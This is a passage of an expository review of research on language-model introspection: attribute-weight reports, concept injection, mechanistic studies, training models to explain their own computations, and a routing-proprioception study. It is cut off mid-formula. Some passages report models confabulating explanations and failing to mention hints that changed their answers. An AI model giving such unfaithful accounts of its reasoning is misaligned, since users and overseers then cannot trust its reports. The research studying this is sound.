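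The estimated weights correlated with the random ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation, so the models had learned the preferences well but not exactly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which uses the same task, likewise defines faithfulness as the correlation between a model's report and the weights behind its choices, whether or not those weights match the training target.

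To collect the reports, Plunkett and colleagues again showed the models two options, but told them not to reveal a decision and to state only how heavily they had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. The researchers asked ten times for each character, in separate context windows, and averaged the answers.

The researchers also asked the original GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the same questions and compared their answers with the trained models' weights. If common sense about condos had been enough to guess the weights, the original models would have done well too.

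| Reports compared with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same model after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Preferences never instilled, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| Preferences never instilled, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

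The main result is the difference between the first two rows. After training only on choices, the models could report something about the weights that the original models could not.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results. Since each character has its own random weights, a model could not have learned Thor's weights for refrigerators from a correct report of Macbeth's weights for condos. It must have become better at reporting weights it had already learned. After this training, the correlations were close to the highest that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people, about .80.

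The last two rows cover 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models chose based on what they already associated with each character, and training on reports also made them better at stating the weights behind these choices. Common sense may help more here, because a model's assumptions about Valjean could shape both its choice of cereal and its account of that choice. But the models had the same common sense before the training, so common sense alone does not explain the improvement.

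### What a correlation of .5 leaves unexplained

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. Correlations of .54 and .50 give shares of 29% and 25%, so the reports do not account for about three-quarters of the variation in the weights. After training on reports, a little under half is still unaccounted for.

If the weights and reports both followed bell curves centred on zero, a correlation of .5 would mean that a model correctly reported the direction of a preference, such as whether it favoured high or low ceilings, about two times in three. Guessing would be right half the time. At a correlation of .75, the model would be right about three times in four. That is still too unreliable for a user who wants to know why a model rejected a particular condo.

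Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement rather than the models. Fifty choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and errors in the estimates generally lower the correlation. The regression also assumes that the model adds up weighted attributes, so a correct report from a model that used "take the best" could count as a mistake. The assumption is safer for the instilled preferences, whose training choices were generated from weighted sums, than for Jean Valjean's choice of cereal.

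A high correlation can also hide errors. Suppose the flat-chooser reported each of its weights as 0.5 too high, giving 1.1, 0.8 and 0.6. These numbers correlate perfectly with the true weights, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Yet a machine that used the reported weights would pick flat B by 1.70 to 1.33, whereas the flat-chooser picked A.

### Reading the weights or remembering a fact about them

Even a perfectly accurate report would not show how the model arrived at it. Plunkett and colleagues state that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and that fine-tuning on the choices may, as a side effect, have made the models inclined to report the weights accurately. Singh and colleagues describe the same possibility as a model retrieving a stored fact about itself instead of monitoring its decision process.

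The flat-chooser's factory copy is a stored fact of this kind, and it became outdated when the owner changed the live weights. A language model might similarly have learned the fact "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" and, separately, a tendency to choose low ceilings for him, both from the same 50 examples.

The correlations cannot rule out that the models were reciting memorized weights. A model that had stored the original random weights exactly, and recited them without consulting anything it used to choose, would still have scored .84 or .87, higher than any of the actual reports. One test would be to find the attributes where a model's learned weights differ from the ones in its training, and check which of the two its reports follow. But Plunkett and colleagues suspect that those differences come from common-sense biases, such as a leftover preference for larger condos. Reports that followed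 the learned weights might therefore be drawing on the same common sense, and not on the weights themselves.

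## Do such reports depend on access to the model's own internal states?

A model can describe itself correctly without consulting its internal states. If a chatbot that recommends flats says that it chooses them mainly by size, it may be repeating what the user asked for, summarizing its own recommendations or guessing from what renters usually want. Anyone who read the conversation could have given the same answer.

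A test of access therefore has to use questions that an outside observer couldn't answer. Researchers first compared a model's predictions about itself with an outside observer's predictions about it. More recently, they have changed a model's activations and tested whether it reports the change.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical scenarios. They also trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to predict the first model's responses. The first model still predicted its own responses better. Binder and colleagues took this as a sign of privileged access, because the first model seemed to have information about itself that the second could not learn from examples.

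The access may be modest. The flat-chooser can report which of two imaginary flats it would take by running its scoring routine on both and printing the winner. An outsider without the routine can't do that, but the machine does it without representing anything about how it chooses. Singh and colleagues note that Binder's result is consistent with a model simulating itself in this way. Lindsey calls such abilities self-modelling and would reserve the word "introspection" for access to internal states.

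Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald offered a different explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A model predicts similar models better than dissimilar ones, and no model is more similar to it than itself. Two flat-choosers with the same weights would predict each other perfectly. A flat-chooser could therefore, without access to its own internal states, predict its own choices better than a model with different weights could.

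Song, Hu and Mahowald tested whether models introspect when they make judgements about language. An experimenter can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical and also measure the probability it assigns to that sentence. If the model answers by introspection, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit those of a nearly identical model. They found no advantage beyond what the similarity between models would predict. Binder compared each model with a less similar one, so his result does not rule out similarity as the explanation.

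Another test concerned sampling temperature, which Comșa and Shanahan had accepted that Gemini could introspect on. Song, Lederman and colleagues asked models to write a "crazy" or "factual" sentence at various temperatures, then judge the temperature. According to Aoki and colleagues, models generally reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model given the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature just as accurately.

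The reports therefore fail Song and colleagues' criterion, because they are no more reliable than an outside method that uses the same amount of computation. They are also poorly grounded, because a model can sometimes infer the temperature from its effect on the text's style, but this inference goes wrong when something else determines the style.

### Labels taken from a model's activations

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tried to make a task depend on a model's internal states by computing the correct answers from its activations. They had the model process short descriptions of actions, some of them immoral, such as telling a crying baby that one hates her. They sorted the descriptions into two groups by where the model's activations lay along a particular direction. After seeing labeled examples, the model labeled new descriptions more accurately than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues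 took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

But a model might solve this task by detecting which group contains the wrongdoing. Singh and colleagues removed that clue by shuffling the moral labels before training the classifier that defined the direction. The new direction was arbitrary, but the activations still determined which group each description belonged to. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the original study, fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

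Ji-An and colleagues had instead based some of the labels on the directions along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The classifier matched or beat the model, though it had no access to later activations.

They found the same in a study of conflicting beliefs by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a model that knows the capital of France is Paris reads a text saying it is Rome, then has to predict a measure of how strongly its activations favour each city. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" did better than the models in all four comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. For example, it was right about the strength of the stored belief in Gemma 3 27B 57% of the time, compared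 with 48% for the model. The models could therefore have done as well without access to their internal states, but the results don't prove that they lacked it.

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text held constant. Their models had to write the same sentence 50 times, receiving a score after each attempt and trying to raise it. In two conditions, the score was calculated from the model's activations and rewarded either a more positive or a more negative representation of the sentence. In a third, it was random. For neutral sentences from film reviews, the representations drifted towards the positive in all three conditions. Some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent across four models and three sets of sentences.

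### How concept injection works

The surest way to stop a model from inferring its state from the text is to change the state and leave the text alone. Lindsey's method, concept injection, does this as follows:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it answers. Do the same with many other words, and subtract the average of those recordings from the one for bread. The remaining numbers form a vector that stands for bread.
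2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, add the vector to the activations at the chosen layer from just before the trial begins until the end of the answer.
4. On control trials, ask the same question and add nothing.

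The addition is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the model's activations at that layer, $v$ is the vector for bread and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. If $\alpha$ is too low the model notices nothing, and if it is too high the answer turns to nonsense.

Lindsey tried this on nine Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. At the best strength and layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network), Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

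Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before it mentioned the concept. Otherwise the model might have inferred the injection from its own writing about bread, as the stranger could. The yes-or-no question also makes the test harder to pass by accident. A vector for bread may well push a model to say "bread", but it has no obvious connection to the idea of tampering. For this reason, Morris and Plunkett consider detection the best existing test against causal bypassing, where an intervention changes the report without acting through the state itself.

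Injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the models normally answer no, and they did not answer yes more often. He also considered that a model injected with the concept of bread, for example, might claim to detect an injection because doing so lets it talk about bread. When he invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept it liked if it had detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

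Other models seem to have a bias towards yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researcher Godet found that injections pushed Mistral-22B towards "yes" about as much when the question was whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was about the injection. He later found above-chance detection in a task without yes-or-no answers, so the bias does not explain all of the results.

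The effect is fragile even in Claude. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept itself. It did best on abstract nouns such as "betrayal". It noticed random vectors only when they were several times stronger than concept vectors, and then in 9 of 100 trials.

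Much of what the model adds to a correct detection may be confabulated. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capitals into Opus 4.1, the model correctly connected it with loudness or shouting, but also called it "overly intense", which he could not check. He stresses that models still fail most of the time and that they don't encounter such injections in training or ordinary use.

### What happens between injection and report

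Macar and colleagues, whom Lindsey advised, looked for the parts of the network that produce the effect. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. With injections at layer 37, the model detected something on about 39% of trials and raised no false alarms.

Macar and colleagues found that the model's default answer is "no". Features in its later layers, which they call gates, promote that answer and are most active when nothing has been injected. Other features, which they call evidence carriers, come just after the point of injection and respond to departures from normal in particular directions. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each with a weak effect, and together they suppress the gates. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model reports an injection.

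To test this account, the researchers left the injection in place but reset 200 gates to their normal activity. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also started the model's answer for it with a statement that it had detected a thought, then measured how often it correctly named the concept. Resetting the gates reduced this only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so the model must name concepts largely by other means.

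The circuit also involves more than a single direction in the activations that favours answering "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors and, separately, its opposite. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs. If there were only one such direction, a vector pointing along it might trigger detection, but the opposite vector could not.

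The ability to detect injected thoughts comes from post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma reported detecting a thought on about 40% of injection trials and 42% of control trials, so it could not tell them apart. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish versions from every stage, still raised many false alarms after it had learned to imitate good answers. These almost disappeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Mixing up which answer was better removed the benefit. No single topic in the data was necessary, and training on any one of them gave the model some ability to tell injection trials from controls.

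Post-training also seems to keep models from reporting some of what they register. Many models learn to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this made Gemma deny injections too. Using a weaker injection, they removed the direction in its activations that leads it to refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar effect by changing only the prompt. When they added an accurate account of how introspection might work, detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. Lindsey's 20% therefore partly measures how willing Claude was to report an injection.

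### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Qwen's rate for naming the right concept never exceeded 13.9%, and Llama's never exceeded 12.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm, but with 30 and 50 control trials, the true false-alarm rates could be several per cent.

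Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, pleasant and concrete things, whatever the injected concept. If the models had partial access to its content, we would expect more near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald therefore think that the models detect only that something is odd, and that when they name the right concept, it is because the injection makes them more likely to say the word. Three further results fit this view. Having the model say the injected word earlier in the conversation improved its naming of the concept more than its detection of an injection. Stopping the injection before Qwen began its answer barely affected detection, but for injections at later layers it made Qwen much less likely to mention the concept. In settings where they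 timed the answers, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words in and correct ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer, perhaps because the injection takes time to displace "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen unrelated questions. At a setting where it detected injections well, it reported in 29% of coherent answers that it now felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. They concentrated on the layers where reports about itself were clearly more frequent, and an effect remains there. But the raw detection rate for any one of these models plainly includes many reports of injection that don't come from detecting one.

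If they are right, the report "something unusual is affecting me" can be true and grounded, but it would do little to explain why the model turned down a flat.

### An altered state or just an unusual one?

The statements "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are both true on Lindsey's injection trials and both false on his control trials. A model could therefore score perfectly by detecting only that its state is unusual.

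To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a condition that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with bread and that everything it wanted to say related to bread. They first gave models two possible answers: an injected thought or no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary control trials, and Llama detected injections much more often than Claude had. But both also reported injected thoughts when given the bread prompt without an injection.

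Singh and colleagues then gave the models a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result when there were two possible answers, also failed when there were three.

An obsessive prompt does change a model's internal state, so a model that reports an intrusive thought about bread may be right about the thought and wrong only about where it came from. Still, Singh and colleagues have good grounds for saying that these reports are not specific to tampering with activations. They could not run the test on the Claude models because outsiders have no access to those models' activations.

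Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replied in September with *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, which uses a task in which the text never varies. The model sees ten labelled words. The experimenters inject a vector at one of them, or at none, and the model has to answer with that word's label or "none". They look only at the first token of the answer, so the model can't use anything it has written as evidence.

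| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10% of the time. When Zou and colleagues put the concept's own word in the list and injected nothing, models rarely picked it out, so an odd word alone is not enough to produce the effect. Injecting random vectors of the same size did not work either. These figures are for concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well. They also average over several kinds of label. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama named a position on 87% of trials without an injection.

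The study also traced how the models produce these reports. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. Zou and colleagues combined the middle-layer heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the second word in 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

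Zou and colleagues consider detecting an anomaly to be a form of introspective access, not an alternative to it, provided that the anomaly is internal, the report depends on it, and the report doesn't simply translate the change into words. Their task rules out the text as the source of the answer. It is less clear that the task meets Singh and colleagues' demand for a second-order process, since a system can give more useful information than a single alarm without representing itself, as a fire panel does when it shows which room has smoke in it.

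In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution. They injected a vector into one of nine sentences and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to identify which one. Early in OLMo 3 32B's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of base training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

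The probe worked even on untrained networks with random parameters. With injections eight times the size of typical activations, it identified the right sentence in 31.5% of cases when reading a token just after the last sentence, and in 21.5% when reading 256 tokens further on. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read anywhere in the network. Models do have to learn to report this trace, but learning to report something so easy to read need not give them access to the rest of their computation.

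Rubin and colleagues' model learned to locate injections without post-training, but Macar and colleagues' base models could not tell injection trials from controls. The tasks differ, and a model that tends to say "yes" when asked whether an injection occurred can still do well when asked where it occurred. Accuracy at locating injections also depended heavily on the layer. The finished base model scored 89.6% for injections at layer 0 but 37.7% for injections of the same strength at layer 6.

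### From implanted concepts to the causes of an answer

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it said something. He showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then wrote Claude's answer himself, for example "bread". When he asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But if he injected the vector for bread before the word, Opus 4.1 was much more likely to say it had meant it. Injecting the vector after the word did not have a similar effect.

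The model therefore judges whether it intended "bread" partly from activations that precede the word, not only from whether the word suits the conversation. Those activations normally carry information about what it was going to say, but here they led to a wrong answer, because Lindsey had supplied the word either way. The model then made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind, whereas its claim to have intended the word was grounded in an internal state. The experiment worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

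Reports of attribute weights are even closer to the reasons for a choice, and experimenters don't have to implant the weights when they ask for a report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* investigates whether such reports come from whatever produces the choices. After 1,000 steps of training on characters' choices, the open model Qwen3-32B chose well, but its reports correlated at only .25 with the weights behind its choices. After 3,000 steps the correlation was .83, although the training had never included a report.

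The study compared accurate and inaccurate reporters that chose about equally well. It added a small set of new parameters to each version of the model and trained them on one further character. It repeated this to obtain 32 matched pairs, then estimated how much each of the new parts contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns, which would be 1 if both tasks relied on the same parts to the same degree, averaged .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones. Reporting drew most heavily on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also drew most heavily on layer 38 in the accurate group, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate group.

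This is the best evidence so far that a language model's report about its preferences can share a cause with its choices. If the accurate models' reports came from a separately stored fact, there would be no reason for the two tasks to overlap more in those models. The study also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share.

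The two groups overlap, though, so the measure can't certify a particular model. The paper suggests that an accurate model with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which produces true reports through an ungrounded process.

The results also suggest that a preference can influence a choice even when it is stored where the model's reporting mechanism can't access it. A smaller Qwen model with 40 layers gave markedly more accurate reports when training changed only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when later layers could change too.

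In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), which Zou and colleagues cite, Wes Gurnee and colleagues address which representations a model can put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human cognition in which information becomes available for speech, memory and planning when it enters a shared space, while much other processing happens outside it. If language models have a similar division, a decision factor outside the workspace could affect an answer but be missing from even a careful self-report.

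### How far have models met the four conditions?

The answer differs from one kind of state to another.

| What the model reports | Accuracy | Grounding | Internality | Second-order representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its sampling temperature | Poor when the prompt sets the style | Weak | No, since it can read its own text | No evidence |
| That someone injected a concept | Moderate at best, with few false alarms | Yes | Yes | Indirect evidence, disputed |
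| Which concept it was | Low | Yes, but perhaps only as a push towards the word | Uncertain | Little evidence |
| Where the injection was | Well above chance for selected concepts | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Its learned attribute weights | High in some trained models | Some evidence for groups of models | Yes, as far as its own outputs go | Not tested |

Grounding and internality are no longer the main difficulty for injected concepts, because experimenters can change one thing inside the network while keeping the text the same, and the answer changes. Second-order representation is harder to establish, and Singh and colleagues count Macar and colleagues' circuit only as a first step. The circuit's gates respond to whether the network's state is unusual, which is a fact about the network rather than the injected concept. But that may be the only information they carry, and nothing found so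 far resembles the flat-chooser's self-model, which the machine uses to predict and correct its own choices.

An injected concept also may not affect the model's decision. To test self-transparency, an experimenter could inject the concept of quiet while a model chooses between two flats, and then ask what decided the choice. On some trials the injection would make the model choose the quieter flat, and "quiet" would be a correct answer. But a model that only named its most active concept would pass those trials too. The experimenter would therefore also need trials in which the model registers the injection but would have chosen the same flat without it. In those trials, the correct report is that quiet made no difference.

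## Can accurate reporting of internal states be trained or built in?

Most of the models in these experiments had not been trained to describe their own activations, and ordinary training could not have taught them to do so directly. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. People wrote nearly all of that text before the model existed, so it doesn't describe what the model's layers are computing. In later training, human raters or automatic graders reward the answers they prefer. A rater who reads "I chose A because it is larger" can judge whether this sounds reasonable but not whether it is true, so a plausible false explanation can earn as much reward as a correct one.

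Anyone who runs the model can record the missing information, though, because activations are numbers in the computer's memory. Researchers could use these recordings to grade the model's statements about itself for accuracy.

### Training on questions with known answers

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed training a model on many questions about itself whose answers researchers know or can find out. They wanted to find out whether AI systems have morally significant states such as pain or desire, but nobody can check a model's answers to questions about those. If the model learned to answer the checkable questions by consulting its internal states, it might do the same when asked about pain.

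Some of their training questions are about abilities, such as whether the model knows more about one topic than another. Others are about internal processes, such as whether the model checked for wheels when it decided that a picture showed a car, or which text in the input most influenced its answer.

A model could learn to answer many of these questions without introspection. It might have read documents about the abilities of similar models, or it might write out several answers on a topic and judge their quality. Perez and Long therefore recommend removing such documents from the training data and limiting how much the model can reason before it answers. As a control, they also propose training a second copy of the model on similar questions that are not about itself, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" instead of "What is your average accuracy?" If both copies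 then made the same claims about their desires, the introspective training would have contributed nothing to those claims.

The proposal depends on accuracy transferring from one kind of question to another. Researchers would test for this by leaving whole categories of question out of the training. For example, a model trained to report its uncertainty would have to report accurately what influenced its answers before anyone trusted its reports about its desires.

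Self-transparency needs less transfer than this, because experimenters can often check what influenced an answer by removing the influence and running the model again. But Perez and Long also point out that the training might alter the states it was meant to reveal, and it could alter decision factors too.

### Learning to explain a frozen copy

Researchers have since tried training models on facts about their internals. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used three kinds of fact:

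- **What a feature responds to.** If a direction in the activations is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right answer might be "city names". The researchers took most of the answers from an existing catalogue of automatically labelled features.
- **What an activation does.** They ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The right answer stated whether the model's output changed and, if so, to what.
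- **What part of the input matters.** They added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, then ran the model with and without it. The right answer again stated whether the output changed, and to what.

They then trained one model to explain itself and another to explain the first model. Only fully correct answers count toward the scores below.

| What the model had to predict about Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
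|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| The effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The hint task bears directly on self-transparency, since a hint whose removal changes the answer is by definition a factor in the decision. Before training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it changed in about half. Training largely corrected this underreporting, which resembles the tendency of reasoning models not to mention hints.

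It is less clear that Qwen's advantage over Llama came from access to its own states. On the feature task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when it explained itself, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 when it explained Llama 3.1 8B. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 on the same task, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Close relatives thus explained the model as well as it explained itself, as one would expect if similarity between the models were what mattered. Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled those of the model they were explaining. Their main hint experiment compared Qwen only with Llama, so a relative of Qwen might have done just as well there.

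Qwen could also have solved the hint task by simulating what it would answer without the hint. That would be a good way to find out whether the hint mattered, but it would not require Qwen to represent how it chooses.

Li and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty. They kept the original model fixed and trained only the copy that did the explaining. Training changed the copy, including how it answers questions, so it learned to describe the model it used to be. The copy is in the same position as the flat-chooser's module with its factory weights. Li and colleagues call this self-explanation only in a loose sense.

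Doi and colleagues also took their training answers from the model's behaviour before training. They trained each model to name the word that most influenced its label. On texts labelled positive or negative, the share of named words whose removal changed the label rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to about 26% for the larger. Training the models on the correct labels instead made almost no difference to this share. The improvement also carried over between types of explanation, so a model trained to name the most influential word became better at editing a sentence to reverse its own label. Perez and Long hoped for this kind of transfer, though here the tasks were closely related and the models' initial scores were low.

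### A sense of position for language models

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report their own current state. He based this on proprioception, the sense that tells a person with her eyes shut whether her arm is raised. Receptors called muscle spindles register each muscle's length and how fast it is stretching. Her arm has a position whether or not she senses it, and other people can see whether she is right. She can also be wrong, because vibrating a tendon makes people feel movements that are not happening.

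Introspection is different, Geiping argues, because it has no organ of its own and nobody can check its reports from outside. He therefore set out to give language models an equivalent of the position sense, which must meet three criteria:

1. The reported state exists whether or not the model reports it, reporting does not change it, and an observer with access to all the model's computations can check it.
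2. The state is internal, so nobody can simply read it in the model's text, though it may be possible to infer it with enough computation.
3. When the state changes in the normal course of events, the report changes too, even if the text stays the same.

These are close to Lindsey's conditions of accuracy, internality and grounding. Geiping leaves out second-order representation and does not require a separate monitoring circuit, because showing that one exists would be as hard as settling whether models introspect.

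His main example comes from mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for every token. A typical question is "Which expert did layer 17 rank highest for the token 'cat'?" Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. The answer appears nowhere in the conversation, and it has no emotional or moral overtones that might prompt a model to imitate how humans talk about feelings.

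Other questions are about the model's predictions, for example which token, other than the one that followed, it gave the highest probability at a given point. A third group uses the "logit lens", a technique that treats a middle layer's activations as if they were final and reads off the resulting prediction.

Geiping read each correct answer off the same computation he was using to train the model, because answers prepared in advance could become outdated. Every training step changes the parameters, which can change which expert a layer picks for "cat". A model trained on an old answer would have to learn about a state that no longer occurs, and it could improve only by guessing from the surrounding words. In a later stage, the model held conversations in which it answered an ordinary request, then a question about one of the tokens in the conversation. The program ran the finished conversation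 through the current model, recorded the true state and corrected the report.

This guarded against the stale-copy problem. Many of the true answers changed during training, and in those cases the trained models mostly gave the new answer.

The detailed results come from LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a smaller model with 32 experts per layer, so a random guess about the top expert is right 3.1% of the time. Geiping compared the model with a lookup table that always gives the most common answer for the same token, layer and question.

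| Question about a particular token | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert did the layer rank first? | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| What was your strongest prediction, apart from the token that followed? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was your prediction, in bits? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| From which layer on did your final prediction stay the same? | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| What share of the routing weight went to the top expert? | 5.6% | 8.4% |

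A model trained only on the question about the top expert reached 70.5% accuracy, and it was right in 62.5% of the cases that the lookup table got wrong. The ability extended to conversations longer than those in training, and even to questions about the routing behind an earlier answer about routing. Models with 256 experts per layer learned the task somewhat less reliably. Models learned the two questions at the bottom of the table barely or not at all.

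The lookup table is a weak baseline because it uses only the token itself and ignores the rest of the conversation. A second network trained to predict the routing from the whole conversation would be a better one. The results show that the model learned much more than which experts usually handle each token. Without the second comparison, they don't show that an outsider with the same text would have done worse.

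Geiping also used rounding differences to test his third criterion. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on whether they process a conversation alone or in a batch with others. If two experts are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the layer picks, even though the text is identical. In these cases the trained model still named one of the two experts, but it could only guess which one the layer had used.

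He also forced layers to use experts they would not otherwise have used. The models still did better than chance after most of these changes, but not when a random expert replaced the top-ranked one.

These results suggest that the model has mainly learned to work out which expert a layer would favour, rather than to detect which one it used. If two flats had the same total and the flat-chooser tossed a coin, a module that recalculated the totals could identify the two flats but not the one chosen. For most tokens this makes no difference, because the layer uses the expert it favours, but it matters for grounding because such a report depends on the reasons for a choice of expert and may miss the choice itself.

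### Did the training change anything else?

If Perez and Long are right, a model that has learned to report its routing might also get better at other kinds of self-report. Geiping points out that their training questions mostly resemble his own, while the questions about pain and desire require introspection. The skill would therefore have to carry over from one kind of knowledge to another.

His measurements give little sign that it does. Before training, LFM2.5 correctly predicted its own behaviour 41.3% of the time on Binder's task. After the full training, its different versions scored between 38.4% and 39.9%. The version trained on questions about predictions began to report injected concepts in 20.6% of injection trials, but also in 34.9% of trials without an injection. The training had evidently made it more likely to report an injection without making it better at detecting one.

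Measures of honesty and faithfulness stayed broadly the same. The model became less likely to claim human attributes, such as owning a toothbrush. Geiping also tested whether training had made the model's internal states easier for simple classifiers to read, and found no difference.

The model kept most of its other abilities, but some versions got worse at some tasks. After training on all four routing questions, one version's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 87.8% to 77.0%. The version trained on logit-lens questions dropped from 68.5% to 39.0% on a test of general knowledge. Geiping thinks better training settings would probably remove the remaining losses.

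The model was small, and training might transfer more in a larger one. But the results are a reason to doubt that skill at reporting internal facts is a single ability that training can activate.

The same caution applies to introspection fine-tuning, which Ely Hahami and colleagues used to train small models to report disturbances in their activations. According to Rubin and colleagues, such training can make a model better at identifying which sentence an experimenter has disturbed. But a simple classifier can locate a strong disturbance even in an untrained network, so a model can learn this task without learning to report subtler states, let alone its reasons.

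### Turning activations into text and back

Everyone who trains a model on questions about itself needs the right answers. Natural language autoencoders do without them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
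2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector.
3. Training adjusts both copies so that the new vector comes closer to the original one.

If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average of all activations, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

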